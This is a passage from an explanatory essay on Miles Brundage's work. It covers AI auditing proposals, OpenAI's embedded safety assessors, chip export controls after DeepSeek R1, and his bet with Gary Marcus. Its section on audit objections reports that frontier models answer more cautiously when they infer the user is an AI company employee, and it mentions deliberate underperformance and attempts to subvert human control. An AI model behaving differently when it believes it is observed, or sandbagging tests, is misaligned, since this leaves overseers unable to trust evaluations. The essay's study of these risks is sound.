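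Some of its supporters have a more direct interest. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, gave money to AVERI, and two of its staff are co-authors of the paper. Brundage said openly that the insurer values audits as a way to check compliance with standards it is writing. Other co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would probably gain work if audits spread. These interests are a reason for caution about the paper's forecasts of how soon the higher levels will be feasible, but they do not undermine its reasoning, which readers can check for themselves.

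### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 two AI companies promised outside evaluators far more access than before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the industry to slow down and proposed that evaluators working inside the companies verify that it had. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered them the right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

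Later that month the White House released an accord in which AI companies agreed to bring in outside assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord did not define who was qualified to assess them or what independence required. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments, so she benefits from strict rules about who may do them, but Brundage and colleagues had asked for similar rules in January.

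On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert human control. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

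Critics soon pointed out that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

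Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* under the handle thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). But Mowshowitz agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge, and thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep such consulting separate from their audits.

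By the paper's criteria, the pilots seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo will stay for months and see training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, as auditors would at AAL-2. But an AAL-2 audit also looks at a company's wider practices, and these assessments focus on how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehavior. Auditors wouldn't read internal messages until AAL-3. OpenAI's critics are therefore asking for more than the paper's near-term goal, but Altman promised at least that much.

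OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo publishes. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which gives readers some warning that evidence is missing, though they may not learn what the employee said.

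Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

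OpenAI denied this but did not explain what the researchers had done, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly. In 2024 Brundage had told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the risk of speaking up. That advice is harder to accept now that one researcher says he lost his job over his contact with an evaluator.

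### Objections to audits

Methods for testing AI may not keep up with the systems. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but newer models' reasoning does not. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko.

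Brundage and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They propose that auditors at AAL-2 and above look inside models for signs of deliberate underperformance, and they want companies and governments to fund research on better methods. Auditors would also examine things that a model cannot easily disguise, such as whether managers followed the company's release rules. This is a good reason to audit companies as well as models, but it does not make the model tests more reliable. In the filter example, auditors at AAL-3 could be sure that the filter was switched on everywhere and still be wrong about how well it worked.

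There is also a shortage of auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Brundage proposes addressing the shortage with "dream teams" drawn from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, non-profits and universities, though AI companies can outbid all of these for staff.

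Other critics expect auditors to lose their independence. Chiodo pointed out that embedded auditors get a desk and go for drinks with the staff, who become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies also usually choose their assessors. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an outside body to accredit and fund assessors instead.

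The paper's rules deal mainly with money and careers. Auditors' pay could not depend on their findings, auditors would avoid relying on one client for much of their revenue, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would pay. OpenAI's November terms also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules do less to address friendships between auditors and company staff, and AAL-3 could make that problem worse by keeping the lead auditor at one company for years. The better safeguard is an oversight body that can inspect an audit or have another firm repeat it, though according to the paper, such a body may take time to build.

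Critics have also attacked AI evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing catastrophic risks from AI. AVERI is open to the same criticism because one of its donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has long been among the movement's largest funders. Brundage replies that people can support audits whatever they think about existential risk, and AVERI's advisers include Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank outside the movement. An evaluator's beliefs do not make a finding wrong, especially if another auditor with the same access can reproduce it. But disclosing financial interests will not reveal assumptions that most evaluators share, so audits would be more credible if some auditors came from established testing and accounting firms.

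## Posts on computing power, chip exports and how fast AI will advance

Brundage's posts on chips and the pace of AI progress rely less on inside knowledge of OpenAI than his posts about the company do. He mostly argues from public facts about hardware and models, or makes predictions, so readers can check his claims against later events.

### Why computing power is a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. Brundage, then at OpenAI, was one of eight primary authors out of 19. The authors did not all agree with every claim in the paper.

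AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send anywhere, but chips are physical objects. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. Governments can block access to chips, and regulators can count them and measure how much computing they do. A few companies dominate important steps in chipmaking, so a government that influences those companies can affect the supply to everyone else.

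Governments could use control over computing power to find out who is building advanced AI, for instance by making cloud companies report large training runs. They could also direct computing power towards beneficial projects and enforce rules, perhaps by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The US already uses this kind of control by restricting chip exports to China.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that monitoring could invade people's privacy and expose commercial secrets, and that control over chips could concentrate power. As algorithms and hardware improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability. Some specialized models may be dangerous despite needing little computing power. Companies and countries that lose access to chips have reason to evade the controls or develop their own supply. The paper therefore recommends exempting small-scale computing,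 reviewing controls regularly, and using them only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of computing power, biased them towards finding computing power important.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the export controls

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Ball (2025) writes in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that it was the first to publicly match o1, OpenAI's leading model of this kind. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than its American rivals, and some commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Shares in Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, were down 11% when Mowshowitz wrote *DeepSeek panic at the app store*. The article quotes a post by Brundage: "I need the serenity to accept the bad DeepSeek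 takes I cannot change."

Brundage had given a fuller answer in an interview published on 25 January, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025). He had just been complaining on X about an op-ed that said R1 made export controls irrelevant. He agreed that the shortage of chips had pushed DeepSeek to become efficient, but said the company would still rather have more. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money. Brundage asked why not take chips away from American companies too, if having fewer were an advantage.

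He also thought people were drawing conclusions from the first step of a new method, and that OpenAI could move on quickly from o1 because it had more chips for experiments and training. Even if both countries had the same perfect model, he thought each would want to run many copies at once for medical research, cyber defence and other purposes.

Brundage admitted that the controls had side effects and might have led China to invest more in making its own chips, though he was not sure about the latter. His main point was that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive". He wanted more targeted controls that would allow civilian uses in China and block military ones, possibly with trackers on chips. That would require a better-staffed Commerce Department, which he said could "barely turn around rules in response to NVIDIA's latest chips". He feared that Nvidia would use the DeepSeek story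 to get the rules relaxed.

His argument is strong against the claim that R1 proved the export controls useless, but weaker as evidence of how much they slowed China down, because he did not estimate what DeepSeek would have built without them.

### Cheaper AI and no monopoly

A week later, Brundage made a broader prediction in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*: AI that matches and then exceeds human abilities will be easier and cheaper to build than most people expect, and the United States will not have a monopoly on it. He based this partly on his years at OpenAI, where he watched competitors match each advance within a few years at most, and usually within months. Latecomers typically spent much less because they could use published research. He acknowledged that some of the essay's claims needed more evidence.

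Brundage supported tighter export controls in the same essay. Withholding chips can limit how much AI China is able to run, even if there is less to gain from it when China will get superhuman AI anyway. Suppose one country has a million chips, its rival has 100,000, and a certain model takes 150,000 to train. The rival cannot build the model until a new technique halves the number of chips required. The first country can use the technique too, so it can still run ten times as many copies.

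Cheaper AI therefore weakens the argument that export controls can permanently keep a capability out of China, but it does much less to weaken the argument that they can limit how widely China uses it. Reasoning models such as R1 strengthen the second argument because they need a lot of computing power each time someone uses them. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* similarly argues that greater efficiency makes access to computing power more valuable. But a larger supply of chips offers little protection where a single copy of a model could do great harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Brundage wanted the United States to cooperate with China on measuring and reducing such risks. He thought nothing short of a ruinous war could stop China's AI development entirely.

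Many American commentators shared his view of the controls. Ball also concluded that R1 did not invalidate them. The Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that Chinese models still depended on US-made hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander counted Brundage's posts among the three most enlightening sets he had read on DeepSeek. But he noted that OpenAI had been slow to announce o1 while DeepSeek had announced R1 very quickly, so the gap between them looked smaller than it was. That weakens R1 as an example of how fast others catch up.

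The best argument for relaxing the controls, which does not depend on R1, is that there is less reason to accept the harm from restricting trade if AI far beyond human ability is not close. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* traces the 2022 controls to a belief that advanced chips would drive AI progress, at a time when many experts thought progress was only a matter of scale. Brundage would not accept this argument entirely, since he told Schneider that the United States also benefits from a stronger AI sector through economic growth and innovation. But those benefits are more ordinary, so they are a weaker justification for the commercial and diplomatic harm.

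If AI begins to do most AI research, the country with more chips could keep pulling ahead. Brundage briefly allowed for this in the essay, writing that an "intelligence explosion" might give the United States dramatically better models than China. That is the case in which his prediction that nobody will have a monopoly is most likely to be wrong, and in which the argument for export controls is strongest.

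### The liquid analogy

In June 2025, Brundage's *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid* explained why he expected AI to spread. He argued that AI comes in varying amounts, because users can pay for a model to think longer and companies can run more copies of it. As in his resignation essay, he saw no single threshold for AGI, so there was none that only one company could cross. He also argued that AI leaks from the companies that develop it. OpenAI published very little about how o1 worked, but the announcement alone prompted similar projects in many countries.

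Brundage made an exception for hardware, which he called more viscous. China had spent hundreds of billions of dollars trying to catch up in chip manufacturing and was still behind. Someone who stole o1 could run it, but would need OpenAI's computing power to run it at OpenAI's scale. The analogy therefore fits his position on chips well, although it illustrates that position more than it supports it. It doesn't show how long a leader's advantage will last, and even a one-year lead could matter a great deal.

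Brundage recommended preparing for dangerous capabilities to spread instead of relying on a few companies' safeguards. He also recommended protecting the most advanced models from theft, but knew of no company that even claimed it could reliably keep out the most sophisticated attackers.

### Chip exports in 2026

Brundage had told Schneider that China would clearly benefit from looser controls. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but that none had bought any by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. This complicates his argument, because a company such as DeepSeek may want every chip it can get while its government prefers to do without American ones.

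Chinese companies still wanted the computing power, and some rented it abroad. Singapore-based Megaspeed supplied them from data centres in Southeast Asia and was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Extra licensing requirements apply to sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

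Sastry and colleagues foresaw such evasion in 2024 and suggested reporting by cloud companies. The case also shows a limit on governments' ability to withhold chips, since a company in China can use a chip that never enters the country. Enforcement faces obstacles besides understaffing. The Associated Press reported that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

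In March 2025, OpenAI supported "strict export controls" on China, but by October 2026 it had stopped pushing for them, according to congressional aides and lobbyists who spoke to Politico. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre. One lobbyist gave a different explanation, saying there was "no appetite to challenge the president". Anthropic continued to back several of the bills.

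OpenAI did not stay quiet for long. On 13 November, *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was supporting an initiative in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips. Brundage had worried in 2025 about Nvidia's influence on the debate. The episode makes that worry more plausible, but it does not show why OpenAI went quiet or changed course again.

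The administration has still not settled on a policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing export controls, and predicts a policy between the two. It treats AI's ability to improve itself as central to the debate.

### The bet with Gary Marcus

Brundage's most testable prediction is a bet with Gary Marcus, the psychologist and critic of OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which the two men published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks drawn from Marcus's earlier essays. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. None of the tasks involves robotics, and the same AI should do more than one of them, with some tailoring allowed. Each task is limited to around $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work. A panel agreed by both men will decide the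 result.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarize it accurately | Needs a judge, mainly on the humour |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | Plainly done |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Needs a judge on quality and reliability |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Needs a judge on what counts as "almost any" |
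| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Needs a judge on reliability |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Needs a judge on reliability |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Needs a judge |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | Needs a judge |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human help | Needs a judge, though AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics |
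| Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Plainly done for some research-level proofs; the bet requires 20 out of 20 |

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage breaks even if his probability of winning is 10/11, or about 91%. Both men pledged to donate their share whatever happens, so the winner decides where $22,000 goes. The odds are therefore a looser measure of belief than they would be in a bet for personal gain. According to a later note on the bet, the odds reflect Brundage's "strong confidence" and should not be used to infer what Marcus believes.

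An early forecast by 54 people on the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chance at 17%. At that probability, he would lose $16,260 on average. One reader of the bet told Marcus he had probably got a good deal, because the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks go well beyond what most people mean by AGI. Another thought the two writing tasks might be feasible.

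Alexander agreed that Brundage had been too easy on Marcus. He worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery but narrowly fail to write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus could then claim victory over the optimists. But under the rules, Brundage wins if AI does eight of the ten tasks. If AI does the seven that don't require prize-quality work, he needs only one of the other three, such as the discovery.

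AI's results in mathematics have made that route look much more realistic than it did in 2024. But the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery and how much people had helped. Brundage would also need AI to complete all seven other tasks, unless the judges accepted a book or a screenplay. Several of those tasks require AI to avoid mistakes reliably, which one impressive example cannot prove.

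The two men have made the mathematics task easier after Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The 20 test papers may now rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or that can be added to them with limited extra reading. The bet remains open, and the judges may take months after the end of 2027 to decide.
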